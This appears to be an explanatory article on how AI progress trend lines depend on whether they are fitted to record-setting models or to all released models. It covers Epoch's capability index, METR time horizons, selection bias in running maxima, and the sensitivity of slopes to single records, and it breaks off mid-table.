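# Fitting AI progress trends to record-setting models or to all released models

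## What does a trend line of AI progress measure, and which models can it be drawn through?

A trend line of AI progress is a straight line fitted to the test scores of AI models, plotted by release date. Its slope is the rate at which scores rise, and forecasters extend the line to estimate what later models will be able to do. Two lines drawn from the same table of scores can differ, depending on which models they include. A line fitted only to models that beat every predecessor tracks the best system available, while a line fitted to all released models, including small, cheap ones that weren't built to be the best, tracks the average release.

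### Benchmark scores and the Epoch Capabilities Index

A benchmark is a fixed set of test problems with a rule for marking the answers. A model's score is usually the share of problems it gets right, from 0 to 1. No single benchmark works well over long periods. According to Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on AI, benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, which means the best models all score close to full marks and the test can no longer be used to distinguish them. Very hard tests can't be used to distinguish weak models. OpenAI's early language models GPT and GPT-2 would both score zero on FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems, although GPT-2 was much more capable than GPT.

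That example comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), which combined 38 benchmarks into one scale using 1,324 scores from 179 models. Models don't need a score on every benchmark. As long as enough models share some benchmarks, the overlaps show how hard each benchmark is relative to the others. Epoch AI has since applied the approach to 41 benchmarks and publishes the result as the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI).

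The index rests on one formula, which predicts how a given model will score on a given benchmark:

performance = σ(slope × (capability − difficulty)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Each model has a capability, which is its ECI score, and each benchmark has a difficulty and a slope. The logistic function σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. When a model's capability equals a benchmark's difficulty, the term in brackets is zero and the expected score is σ(0), or 50%. A more capable model should score higher, and a less capable one lower.

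The slope sets how fast the expected score rises around that midpoint. Epoch AI illustrates this with WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, and ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles. Both have a difficulty of 145.4, but WeirdML has a slope of 0.08 and ARC-AGI has a slope of 0.21. A model at ECI 140 should score 39% on WeirdML and 25% on ARC-AGI, while a model at ECI 150 should score 59% and 72%. Raising the expected score from 20% to 80% takes about 35 ECI points on WeirdML and about 13 on ARC-AGI.

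The formula determines models' capabilities only relative to one another. Its predicted scores do not change if every capability and difficulty rises by ten, or if they all double and the slopes halve. Epoch AI therefore fixes the scale by setting Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 (August 2025) at 150. These two values carry no uncertainty, and the interval around any other model describes its position relative to them. Epoch stresses that a score of 150 means nothing by itself. Differences between scores are meaningful, and in theory a rise from 100 to 110 is as impressive as a rise from 140 to 150. Likewise, a trend's slope in ECI points per year becomes informative when compared with another slope on the same scale.

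When capability is reduced to a single number, which model holds the record can depend on which benchmarks are included. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, ranked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra first on the general index, at 166 against 164 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. On software engineering benchmarks alone, Fable 5.1 led with 167 to Astra's 164.

### The time horizon and its logarithm

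METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, uses a scale with a more tangible unit. Its time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert needs, at which a model is predicted to succeed half the time. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, timed skilled people on software and research tasks lasting from about a second to many hours, and then ran AI models on the same tasks. For each model they fitted a curve of the same logistic shape as Epoch's:

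probability of success = σ(β × (log horizon − log task time))

The logarithm of the human time represents task difficulty, and the logarithm of the horizon represents capability. The number β sets how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When the task time equals the horizon, the predicted chance is 50%. The horizon measures task difficulty, not how long an AI system can run, and METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns against reading a two-hour horizon as a claim about all two-hour jobs. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. It always succeeded at roughly a third of the tasks that take humans 90 minutes to three hours, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

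Charts of the time horizon use a logarithmic axis because the horizon has grown exponentially. Each doubling takes up the same height on this axis, so a quantity that doubles at regular intervals traces a straight line. The early models, with horizons of seconds or minutes, would lie flat along the bottom of an ordinary axis. METR compared exponential growth with linear and hyperbolic alternatives for models released from 2019 to March 2025, and the exponential fitted far better. Kwa and colleagues found a doubling time of 212 days, with a 95% interval of 171 to 249, which means the horizon grew a little over threefold a year. The pace has since quickened. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), summarising MIT Technology Review, gives a doubling time of four months for the plot that METR replaced in November 2026.

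Doublings on this axis may not all be equally hard to achieve, even if the trend line is straight. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty for AI rises evenly with the logarithm of human time. It found that difficulty barely rose between 2 and 30 minutes of human time, so going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains. At the top of the scale, METR considered measurements above 16 hours unreliable with the task suite it was using in mid-2026. The November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added much longer tasks.

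The two scales agree fairly well. Ho and colleagues found that their capability estimates tracked the logarithm of the time horizon with an R² of 0.85, where 1 would be a perfect fit. When Epoch launched the ECI, a gain of 5 points corresponded to roughly one doubling of the time horizon.

### Fitting a line to dated scores

The usual way to turn dated scores into a trend is least squares. Of all possible straight lines, the method picks the one for which the squared vertical distances between the points and the line add up to the smallest total. Its slope is

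slope = Σ (date − mean date)(score − mean score) / Σ (date − mean date)²

The line's slope is in ECI points per year if dates are in years and scores are in ECI points. Epoch AI's line through the record-setting reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, rises from 147.6 in early June 2025 to 161.8 a year later. This is a rise of about 14 points, which matches the yearly rate Epoch AI reports.

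A trend line's level and slope can be wrong independently of each other. If a set of tasks happens to be easy for AI systems, every model's score is too high, which raises the whole line without making it steeper. Kwa and colleagues trusted their slope more than any one model's horizon because much of the error in their estimates was common to all the models.

An invented list of six models shows how the choice of models affects a trend line. Three companies, North, South and East, released the models at intervals of exactly half a year. An open-weight model has trained parameters that anyone can download and run; the other models here are closed.

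| Model | Release | Company | Weights | Score | Running maximum | Sets a record? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | January 2023 | North | closed | 100 | 100 | yes |
| B | July 2023 | South | open | 90 | 100 | no |
| C | January 2024 | North | closed | 108 | 108 | yes |
| D | July 2024 | South | open | 102 | 108 | no |
| E | January 2025 | East | closed | 120 | 120 | yes |
| F | July 2025 | North | open | 114 | 120 | no |

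The running maximum, also called the frontier envelope, is the highest score that any model has reached by a given date, so it never falls. A record-setting model is one that scored higher than every earlier release. Many charts label these models "state of the art on release". Here the record-setting models are A, which counts because it is first on the list, C and E. Their scores and release dates make up the record series. The series excludes B, D and F, even though F scored 24 points higher than B and would have set a record if it had come out before E.

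For the record series, the mean date is January 2024 and the mean score is 109.3. Model A is one year before the mean date and 9.3 points below the mean score, so it contributes 9.3 to the numerator. Model E is one year after and 10.7 points above, so it contributes 10.7. Model C falls on the mean date and contributes nothing. Dividing the total of 20 by the denominator, 1 + 0 + 1 = 2, gives a slope of 10 points a year. C could have scored anything between A and E without changing the slope, because only their scores affect it.

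The same arithmetic works for any other selection from the list:

| Model set | Models | Slope, points per year | Height of the line in July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record-setting | A, C, E | 10.0 | 124.3 |
| Full population | A to F | 8.8 | 116.7 |
| Open-weight | B, D, F | 12.0 | 114.0 |
| One developer (North) | A, C, F | 5.5 | 114.6 |

Each of the four lines correctly describes the models it is fitted to. The record series shows how the best available model improves over time. The line through the full model population, meaning every released model with a score in the dataset, describes the typical release, and its slope depends partly on how many weak models companies release and when. The open-weight line tracks the models anyone can download. In the example it is the steepest of the four but also the lowest in July 2025, so a reader who saw only the slopes might think open-weight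 models were ahead. North's developer line, the trend through one company's successive models, is the flattest because North's latest release is an open-weight model that trails the leader.

The line fitted to the record-setting models also reaches 124.3 in July 2025, when no model has scored above 120. The last record was set in January, and the line keeps rising after that while the running maximum stays flat. Fitting a line to the running maximum at all six dates, including those without a new record, gives 9.1 points a year, and a frontier series can be built in other ways too. The invented scores are exact, but real scores contain error, so the highest of many scores tends to be an overestimate.

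Most published frontier trends are fitted to roughly the set of record-setting models. Ho and colleagues included only models that were state of the art at release, and Epoch does the same. METR uses a looser set. Its trend in Kwa and colleagues covers 13 frontier models from 2019 to 2025, and METR cautions that its later measurements don't include all of the most capable models because it lacks the capacity to test every notable release.

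### Epoch's table of September 2026

One dataset, the table behind Epoch's analysis of the ECI frontier, is large enough to allow all four kinds of line. Its scores are as of 1 September 2026. For nearly every model, it gives the developer, release date, ECI score and a 90% interval. It starts in February 2023 with Meta's LLaMA models and ends in mid-August 2026. Figures marked "own calculation" are calculated from this table and do not appear in Epoch's publications.

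The table holds 230 models (own calculation). This is the full model population as defined above, but it doesn't include every model that companies released. Epoch only scores models with results on at least four benchmarks, and it concentrates on those that could plausibly be at the frontier. Small and specialised models are therefore probably underrepresented. The table also has no column for open weights, so anyone who wants a trend line for open-weight models has to identify them by hand.

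Epoch marks 23 of the models as state of the art on release, judging the 13 reasoning models and the 10 non-reasoning models separately. GPT-4.5 counts as a record among non-reasoning models at 137.6, although OpenAI's reasoning model o1 had scored 142.7 two months earlier. Under the stricter definition, which requires a model to score higher than every earlier release, 18 models set records from GPT-4 onward (own calculation). The latest is Claude Fable 5, released on 9 June 2026 with a score of 162.5. None of the 20 later models in the table beat it (own calculation), so a record series excludes them.

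The 90% intervals vary greatly in width. Claude Fable 5's runs from 159.3 to 165.8. The interval for stablelm-tuned-alpha-7b, a small model from April 2023 with a score of 54.3, runs from 32.6 to 71.8, a width nearly twice the distance between the two anchor models. The weak early models that appear only in the full population often have the least certain scores.

Epoch computed the September scores with an older method, which Ho and colleagues describe as a least-squares fit of the logistic formula to all the benchmark results at once. In November 2026 Epoch moved to a Bayesian model, which keeps the formula but estimates a range of plausible values for each capability. Barry (2026), in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*, gives better-justified uncertainty estimates as a reason for the change. The change moved scores by only about 1 point on average for models stronger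 than GPT-4, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*.

Later scores are still not exactly comparable with the September table. Epoch estimates all models and benchmarks together, so a new result for one model can shift the scores of others. Lee reported a score of 166 for GPT-6 Astra, while Bogaart and colleagues reported 169; new results, the new method or both may explain the difference. Bogaart and colleagues also reported a new record of 174 for Claude Fable 5.2, released on 9 November. Adding that score to the September series would mix real progress with the effects of the recalculation, and a shift of 3 points is about a fifth of the yearly gain on Epoch's reasoning-model line.

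## Why does a running maximum read too high, and when does that change the slope?

In Epoch AI's September table, the 90% interval for Claude Fable 5's score is 6.5 points wide. The score is uncertain partly because it depends on which benchmarks people happened to run. Measurement noise is the part of a score that would change if someone measured the model again or used other comparable tests. For each model,

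observed score = true capability + noise

The noise averages zero, and its standard deviation, σ, measures its typical size. If the noise is normally distributed, Claude Fable 5's interval implies a σ of about 2 points (own calculation), which most of the examples below use.

Noise is as likely to raise a model's score as to lower it, but a model is more likely to set a record when noise raises its score. The running maximum therefore tends to lie above the true capability of the best model, even if each individual score is unbiased.

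### The highest score among equally good models

Suppose two models are equally capable and their scores have independent, normal noise with standard deviation σ. On average, the scores differ by 1.13σ and the true value is halfway between them, so the higher score is about 0.56σ too high.

The same reasoning extends to k equally good models. Let Φ(x) be the chance that one model's noise, in units of σ, falls below x. The chance that all k fall below x is Φ(x) multiplied by itself k times, or Φ(x)^k. The rate at which this chance rises with x is the probability density of the largest noise term, k φ(x) Φ(x)^(k−1), where φ is the normal bell curve. Averaging x over that density gives the bias:

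expected maximum = true capability + c(k)σ, where c(k) = k ∫ x φ(x) Φ(x)^(k−1) dx

*Order statistics for normal distributions* (Cook, 2022) gives the general formula, which also covers every rank below the highest. For large samples, *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function* (Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues, 2024) approximates c(k) by (0.2069 ln(ln k) + 0.942)⁴. The last row here uses this approximation.

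| Equally good models, k | c(k) | Bias in points if σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 1.1 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 2.3 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 3.1 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 5.0 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 6.5 |

The bias keeps growing as the number of models increases, but more and more slowly. Going from 1 model to 10 adds 1.54σ, from 10 to 100 adds 0.97σ, and from 100 to 1,000 adds 0.73σ.

Suppose companies release 100 identical models one after another, with σ = 2. On average, the running maximum starts at the true value, is 3.1 points above it after the tenth release, and is 5 points above it after the hundredth. A chart of the running maximum would show 5 points of progress, about a third of the yearly gain on Epoch's reasoning-model line, although no model was better than the first.

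Sports records can also keep improving while athletic performance stays constant, and *Evolution of athletic records* (2007) derives formulas for this effect. After allowing for it, the paper found true improvement in only 20–50% of the disciplines whose world records it examined.

The table assumes that each model's noise is independent of the others', which is close to the worst case. *On the cover time of the emerging giant* (2018), a mathematics paper, notes that independent normal variables give the largest expected maximum asymptotically. Errors that all models share don't affect how the models rank. If half the noise variance is common to all ten models, only the other half affects the ranking. That half has a standard deviation of 1.4 points, so the bias falls from 3.1 points to 2.2. The shared half can still make every score too high or too low, but it does so for any set of models.

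### Level bias and slope bias

If every score is the sum of two parts, the least-squares slope is the sum of the slopes fitted to each part separately. The slope of an observed frontier therefore equals the slope of the true frontier plus the slope of the bias. A constant bias has a slope of zero, so it doesn't change the fitted slope.

Suppose the true frontier rises from 100 to 110 to 120 over two years, and each year five equally good models compete for the record with σ = 2. On average, the records will be 102.3, 112.3 and 122.3. A line fitted to these records has the correct slope of 10 points a year but is 2.3 points too high, so anyone using it to date a milestone will get a date nearly three months too early.

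The slope changes only if c(k)σ changes over time. Either factor can change, and one can rise while the other falls. A model is a contender if it is close enough to the frontier to set the record with a lucky score.

| What changes | Bias at the start | Bias at the end | Effect on the slope, points per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (k = 5, σ = 2) | 2.3 | 2.3 | 0 |
| Contenders grow from 2 to 10 in two years, σ = 2 | 1.1 | 3.1 | +1.0 |
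| σ falls from 3 to 1.5 in three years, k = 5 | 3.5 | 1.7 | −0.6 |
| Contenders grow from 2 to 10 and σ falls from 3 to 1.5, both in three years | 1.7 | 2.3 | +0.2 |

In the second row, a larger field makes the frontier appear to advance faster than it does. In the third, better measurement makes it appear to advance more slowly, because the early records were more inflated than the late ones. A running maximum can therefore read too high and still understate progress, if its bias shrinks over time. When both changes happen together, their effects nearly cancel.

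These slope biases are small compared with the frontier's slope of about 14 points a year on Epoch's scale. An extra point a year would be about 7% of that slope. The biases matter more when comparing two slopes that differ by only a point or two a year.

There is some evidence on how σ has changed. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, built a capability scale to measure how fast AI prices fall at constant quality. The scale draws on 4,605 scores for 782 models across 64 benchmarks, and its rankings agree closely with Epoch's, with a rank correlation of 0.93 across 504 models. Zhu expected the strongest models to have the least certain scores, because benchmarks saturate, but found the opposite. The median standard error, which plays the role of σ here, falls from 0.187 in the weakest fifth of models to 0.084 in the strongest fifth. It is also about half as large for 2026 releases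 (0.097) as for 2024 releases (0.197). (These figures are in the units of Zhu's own scale, not in ECI points.)

The main cause is that companies and leaderboards run strong models on more benchmarks, and more scores make the estimate more precise. A model's capability alone explains 13% of the variation in standard errors, and adding the number of scores per model raises that share to 69%.

If σ has halved, the bias has halved too, provided the number of contenders has stayed the same. Growth in the field would cancel that reduction only if it doubled c(k), which takes an increase from two contenders to five, or from five to about 60. Better measurement has therefore probably made recent frontier lines slightly too flat, unless the field was very small in 2024.

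Zhu's medians cover all models, so they may not match the trend among the few contenders at the frontier. Zhu's statistical model also assumes the same amount of noise on every benchmark, so a standard error can fall only because a model has more scores or because its benchmarks separate models more sharply. The standard errors would therefore not reflect any extra noise that saturated benchmarks have added to frontier scores.

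### Real differences between models

The contenders so far have been equally good, so the winner's lead has not reflected any real difference in quality. Actual models do differ in quality. If ten companies each try to build the best system and one succeeds, people can use that better system, and a frontier line should include it.

Let τ be the standard deviation of true capability among the contenders. With τ = 1.5 and no noise, the best of ten models would be 1.54 × 1.5 = 2.3 points better than the average contender, and the whole lead would be real. Noise with σ = 2 widens the spread of the scores to √(1.5² + 2²) = 2.5 points. The highest of the ten scores then lies 1.54 × 2.5 = 3.8 points above the average. It exceeds the true capability of the best model by 1.5 points, half the 3.1 points for equal models. If the true capabilities are also normally distributed, the general formula is

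bias of the frontier = c(k) × (√(τ² + σ²) − τ)

The bias shrinks as τ grows, because a model that is clearly better than the rest needs little luck to come first. With τ = 4, the bias is only 0.7 points. Smith and Winkler (2007), in a correction to their earlier paper, report the same pattern in simulated choices between alternatives, where the expected disappointment decreases as the true values move further apart.

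Real differences between contenders also change how a larger field affects the slope. When the number of contenders grows from 2 to 10 with τ = 1.5, the true capability of the best one rises by about 1.5 points, even if the average contender doesn't improve. This is real progress at the frontier, but it comes from more attempts, so a forecaster who extends the line is assuming that the number of attempts will keep growing. Each further gain from adding contenders also requires a larger increase in their number.

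### The winner's curse

Using a record score to judge how good a particular model is usually produces a larger overestimate than using record scores to fit a frontier line, because the model with the highest score isn't always the best one. Statisticians call this the winner's curse, meaning that whatever scored highest in a noisy comparison tends to be worse than its score. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) describes the same effect in decision analysis, where people pick the option with the highest estimated value and are then disappointed by the result.

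The size of the correction follows from the two spreads. Suppose a model belongs to a group of peers with average capability μ and true spread τ. Its score varies for two reasons, real differences with variance τ² and noise with variance σ². On average, only the first part of any lead over the peers is real. The expected true capability, given the score, is

μ + λ(score − μ), where λ = τ² / (τ² + σ²)

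The number λ is the reliability of the scores. It is 1 when there is no noise and 0 when the models are all equal. With τ = 1.5 and σ = 2, λ is 2.25 / 6.25 = 0.36. If a model sets a record 3 points above the average of its peers, its expected true lead is therefore about 1.1 points, and the other 1.9 points are expected to disappear on a new, equally noisy test.

The 1.1-point estimate has a standard deviation of 1.2 points, so there is roughly an 18% chance that this record-setting model is really below the average of its peers.

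This adjustment is called shrinkage because it pulls every estimate towards the group's average, the noisiest ones most. Zhu uses the same formula as one of three ways to handle measurement error, grouping models by the month they first appeared in the price data. In Zhu's data, the true variance within such a group is 0.275. A model with the median standard error of 0.135 has a reliability of 0.94, so its estimate hardly moves. The least certain model, with a standard error of 3.337, has a reliability of 0.02, so its adjusted estimate is almost entirely the group's average (own calculations).

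Much of the difference between a reliability of 0.94 and one of 0.36 comes from the choice of peers. One month's models include small, cheap ones as well as flagships, and in such a varied group a high score is good evidence of high capability. Flagships from leading companies are much more alike, so the same amount of noise accounts for more of the gaps between their scores. Analysts also have to choose the peer group by something other than its scores, because comparing a record only with other high-scoring models would bring back the selection effect that the formula is meant to correct.

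### How many records does chance produce?

The number of records in a series is a separate clue to whether anything is improving. Suppose that n scores are exchangeable, meaning that every order of them is equally likely, as it would be if models were not getting better. The latest of n scores is then the highest with probability 1/n. Adding up these chances gives

expected number of records = 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n

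The sum grows very slowly. For 1,000 exchangeable observations the formula predicts only 7.49 records, and for a million only 14.39, far fewer than most people guess. Glick (1978), in *Breaking Records and Breaking Boards*, tested the formula on 65 years of monthly rainfall in Vancouver, for which it predicts 4.76 records per series. Glick counted record highs and lows for each month of the year, reading each series forwards and backwards, and found an average of 4.77.

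The same sum for the 230 models in Epoch's September table is about 6, with a standard deviation of about 2. The table contains at least 18 records under the strict definition (own calculations). Chance would almost never produce so many, so the count alone is strong evidence that capability has been rising, but it doesn't measure how fast.

Counting records per year would be weaker evidence. *Records in stochastic processes* (Wergen, 2012) reviews a 1975 model by Yang in which the number of athletes grows exponentially but the athletes get no better. Records then arrive at a constant rate. For example, if the number of competitors doubles every year, about half of everyone who has ever competed is competing this year, so this year's group has about an even chance of holding the all-time record. A steady flow of AI records could likewise come partly from a growing number of releases.

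The theory changes when scores have a steady upward trend. Ballerini and Resnick studied this case in the 1980s, with sports records in mind. In their model, each score is a random term plus a trend that rises by a fixed amount d with each release. The random term covers all scatter around the trend, including real differences between models and measurement noise. Ballerini and Resnick proved that if the random term has a finite mean, the chance of a new record settles at a constant level above zero instead of falling towards zero. The number of records therefore eventually grows in proportion to the number of models.

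In most cases that constant is hard to calculate. Franke, Wergen and Krug (2010), in *Records and sequences of records from random variables with a linear trend*, give an exact formula for one convenient case, the Gumbel distribution, which resembles a bell curve with a longer upper tail. If d is in units of that distribution's scale, the chance that the nth model sets a record is

p(n) = (1 − e^(−d)) / (1 − e^(−nd))

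With d = 0.1, the tenth model has a 15% chance of setting a record, compared with 10% if there were no trend. The hundredth has a 9.5% chance, compared with 1%.

By the same mathematics, with Gumbel scatter around a steady trend, the running maximum lies above the trend line by ln(1/p(n)) on average. With d = 0.1, this excess is zero for the first model, 1.9 units after ten models and 2.35 after a hundred, and then practically stops growing (own calculation). Older models fall too far behind to hold the record, so the number of models that could hold it levels off. The running maximum then rises parallel to the trend, so it overstates the level but not the slope.

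At the start of the series, however, the running maximum rises too steeply. The first model is automatically a record, so its score has no selection bias. Over the first ten models, the trend rises by 0.9 units and the running maximum by 2.8. Over the next 90, the trend rises by 9.0 and the running maximum by about 9.5. A short record series that starts with whichever model came first can therefore exaggerate progress, even when the noise and the pace of releases are constant.

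A change in the pace of releases has a similar effect. If companies release four times as many models a year while yearly progress stays the same, the gain per release falls from 0.1 to 0.025. The excess then rises from 2.35 to about 3.7 units, and the running maximum is too steep while the excess is rising.

### Why record series fit too well

Record series usually lie close to a straight line, in large part because of how they are made. Each point must be higher than the last, and the series leaves out the models that fell short, which would have shown how much scores vary. A good fit is therefore weaker evidence that the trend is well measured than people often think.

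Glick's rainfall table can be used to test this. In 65 Februaries between 1900 and 1966, Vancouver set rainfall records in 1900, 1901, 1902, 1918 and 1961, rising from 5.95 inches to 15.26. Here are the lines through the five records and through all 65 Februaries (own calculations), with R² as the share of the variation that each line explains:

| Februaries included | Slope, inches per year | Standard error of the slope | R² |
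|---|---|---|---|
| The 5 records | 0.13 | 0.04 | 0.82 |
| All 65 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

By the usual formulas, the line fitted to the records shows a strong and statistically significant increase in rainfall, even though the full data show no clear trend.

The formulas fail because they assume that each point scatters around the line independently of the others, but whether a score enters a record series depends on every score before it. In simulations with several distributions, Franke and colleagues found that even with a steady trend, one record tends to make another less likely in the next step. An unusually lucky score sets a mark that the next few models fail to beat. Fitting a line to the running maximum at regular dates worsens the problem, because a lucky score reappears at every date until a model beats it, and the formulas count each appearance as new evidence.

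Taking a running maximum also often leaves very few points to fit. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) collected scores for 39 models released from 2019 to 2025 and took the running maximum on each of five benchmarks, which left 7 to 10 points per benchmark. Krakauer then fitted a straight line and two S-shaped curves, the logistic and the Gompertz, to each series. Each S-curve has four parameters, so the shortest series, with seven points, leaves only three degrees of freedom to judge the fit.

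Krakauer chose between the shapes with the Akaike information criterion (AIC), which rewards a close fit and penalises extra parameters. Lower values are better, and by a common rule of thumb differences below about 2 mean little.

| Benchmark | Points | AIC, logistic | AIC, Gompertz | AIC, line | Chosen shape | Estimated ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 7 | 25.9 | 26.1 | 27.0 | logistic | 94% |
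| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 10 | 44.3 | 45.0 | 43.5 | line | none |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 9 | 43.5 | 44.8 | 36.0 | line | none |
| HumanEval (programming) | 10 | 35.8 | 34.7 | 37.0 | Gompertz | 104% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate science) | 8 | 16.7 | 16.8 | 29.6 | logistic | 92% |

For HumanEval, the best-scoring curve levels off at 104%, above the maximum possible 100%, and it beats the logistic curve by only 1.1. On MMLU and GSM8K, all three shapes are within 1.5 of one another, so we can't tell from the data whether progress is slowing. The results are clear only on MATH, where the line scores best, and on GPQA Diamond, where an S-curve scores better than the line but neither S-curve is clearly better than the other. Krakauer describes conclusions from such a small dataset as provisional.

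For each benchmark, the same paper also fits a straight line through all the models with a score. Release date explains 47% of the variation on GSM8K and 72% on GPQA Diamond, with the other benchmarks in between. The remaining 28–53% comes from noise, real differences between models released around the same time, and any curvature that a straight line misses. A record series leaves out most of the models that show this variation.

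## How much do published frontier lines depend on a few uncertain records?

Epoch AI fitted two lines to the records in its September table. One covers 13 reasoning models, from o1-mini in September 2024 to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, and rises 14 points a year. The other covers 10 non-reasoning models, from GPT-4 in March 2023 to GPT-4.5 in February 2025, and rises 6 points a year. With so few models, one doubtful score could determine a line's slope. The reasoning line depends little on any single score, but the non-reasoning line depends heavily on GPT-4's.

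### Records won by less than a point

Each series starts with a model that had no earlier record to beat. That leaves 21 records that overtook another model, and six of them did so by less than a point:

| New record | Score (90% interval) | Previous record | Score (90% interval) | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Pro | 150.29 (148.88–152.47) | GPT-5 | 150.00 (fixed) | 0.29 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 126.51 (122.14–128.87) | GPT-4 | 126.19 (120.78–130.06) | 0.32 |
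| o3-pro | 147.51 (145.97–151.30) | o3 | 147.06 (145.34–148.51) | 0.45 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash (February 2025) | 135.80 (132.72–137.61) | Gemini 2.0 Flash (December 2024) | 135.16 (124.33–136.92) | 0.64 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 162.48 (159.33–165.76) | GPT-5.5 Pro | 161.71 (158.95–164.88) | 0.77 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash (December 2024) | 135.16 (124.33–136.92) | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024) | 134.29 (129.85–138.73) | 0.87 |

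In every row, the previous record's score lies inside the new record's interval. Only four of the 21 records (o1, o3, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.5 Pro) have an interval entirely above the previous record's score (own calculation).

If the errors in the two scores were independent, the intervals would imply only about a 60% chance that Claude Fable 5 is really better than GPT-5.5 Pro (own calculation). The true chance is probably somewhat higher, because some errors, such as a misjudged benchmark difficulty, move both scores together. Epoch's newer Bayesian method gives such probabilities directly. In November, Bogaart and colleagues put the chance that GPT-6 Astra is more capable than Claude Opus 5.5 at 72%, and more capable than Claude Fable 5.1 at 99%. In October, Astra had been level with Opus 5.5 and 3 points ahead of Fable 5.1. A recent model that leads another by 3 points is therefore close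 to certain to be more capable, while a lead of under a point is only weak evidence of this.

Statistics about who leads, and for how long, have the same weakness. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, the top spot on the index changed hands 17 times after Claude 3 Opus took it in February 2024, and the median stay was about seven weeks. Some of those changes depended on fractions of a point, and a slightly different set of benchmarks could have reversed them.

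The slope is much less sensitive to uncertain records. Removing the three narrow records on the reasoning line (o3-pro, GPT-5 Pro and Claude Fable 5) changes it from 14.2 to 14.1 points a year (own calculation). A narrow record is by definition close to the one before it, so including or excluding it barely moves the line. Leaving out any one of the 13 models gives a slope between 13.8 and 14.6 points a year (own calculation).

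### The "Pro" versions

Five of the 13 reasoning records are OpenAI's "Pro" versions: o3-pro, GPT-5 Pro, GPT-5.2 Pro, GPT-5.4 Pro and GPT-5.5 Pro. These use more computation per answer than the standard model and cost much more. (Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro are ordinary flagships, despite the name.)

The Pro versions' lead over their standard versions has grown. o3-pro and GPT-5 Pro led by less than half a point, but GPT-5.2 Pro led by 1.8 points, GPT-5.4 Pro by 2.1 and GPT-5.5 Pro by 3.0. Each gap is noisy, but a widening gap makes the frontier line steeper.

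If we exclude the five Pro versions and rebuild the record series from the remaining reasoning models, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 become records and the series has 11 models. Its slope is 13.2 points a year, and its line ends about a point lower in June 2026 (own calculations). So roughly one of the 14 points a year depends on counting models that few people use for everyday work. Those models belong in the series if the question is what AI can do at any price, but the slower line, which excludes them, is the better guide for forecasting what most customers will be running.

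### GPT-4 and the slope of the non-reasoning line

The line through the ten non-reasoning records has a slope of 6.4 points a year. Without GPT-4, the slope is 10.8 (own calculations).

GPT-4 has so much influence because of its date. In a least-squares fit, a model affects the slope more the further its release is from the mean date, which is called leverage. The mean date of the ten records is July 2024. GPT-4 came out 483 days before the mean, and the next record, Claude 3 Opus, came out 131 days before it. The denominator of the slope formula is the sum of the squared distances from the mean date, and GPT-4 accounts for 58% of it. Lowering GPT-4's score by one point raises the slope by 0.44 points a year.

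| GPT-4's score | Reason for trying it | Slope, points per year |
|---|---|---|
| 130.1 | top of its 90% interval | 4.7 |
| 126.2 | Epoch's estimate | 6.4 |
| 121.9 | score of the June 2023 version | 8.3 |
| 120.8 | bottom of its 90% interval | 8.8 |
| left out | | 10.8 |

GPT-4's score of 126.2 may be too high. OpenAI's update three months later scored more than 4 points lower, and it would be odd if the model had become that much worse. Globaia, a website that charts Epoch's data, puts the March 2023 frontier at 122, although that may be the June version's score.

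Measurement error still can't explain the whole difference between 6.4 and 10.8 points a year. The ten-model line would rise 10.8 points a year only if GPT-4 had scored about 116, well below the bottom of its interval (own calculation). GPT-4 would then have lost its lead within months, because Claude 2, which Anthropic released in July 2023, scored 119.5.

GPT-4 topped the index for roughly a year, as Epoch AI noted in July 2026, while the next longest lead, by o1, lasted a little over three months. The length of GPT-4's lead doesn't depend on its exact score. Even if its score should have been only 122, no other model that the table dates to 2023 would have beaten it, and the first to do so would have been GPT-4 Turbo in January 2024. An analyst who drops GPT-4 therefore loses evidence that the frontier barely moved for most of a year.

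Dropping it also shortens the period. The ten records span almost two years, while the remaining nine run only from the end of February 2024 to the end of February 2025. The figure of 10.8 is a fair estimate for that year but does not cover 2023, and 6.4 averages a nearly flat year and a fast one.

Whether to include GPT-4 matters most when comparing the reasoning and non-reasoning eras. The reasoning line is 2.2 times as steep as the non-reasoning line with GPT-4 in the series, but only 1.3 times as steep without it (own calculation). GPT-4 comes first in the series partly because of how Epoch chose the data. Epoch judged it the first genuinely frontier model in the standard dataset and excluded models from before 2023, although its two earlier analyses had included them. Including earlier records would have moved the mean date back and reduced GPT-4's leverage.

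### Scores that change after publication

Epoch estimates all models together, so a record's height can change long after its release. Some scores moved by several points within weeks:

| Model | Earlier score | Later score |
|---|---|---|
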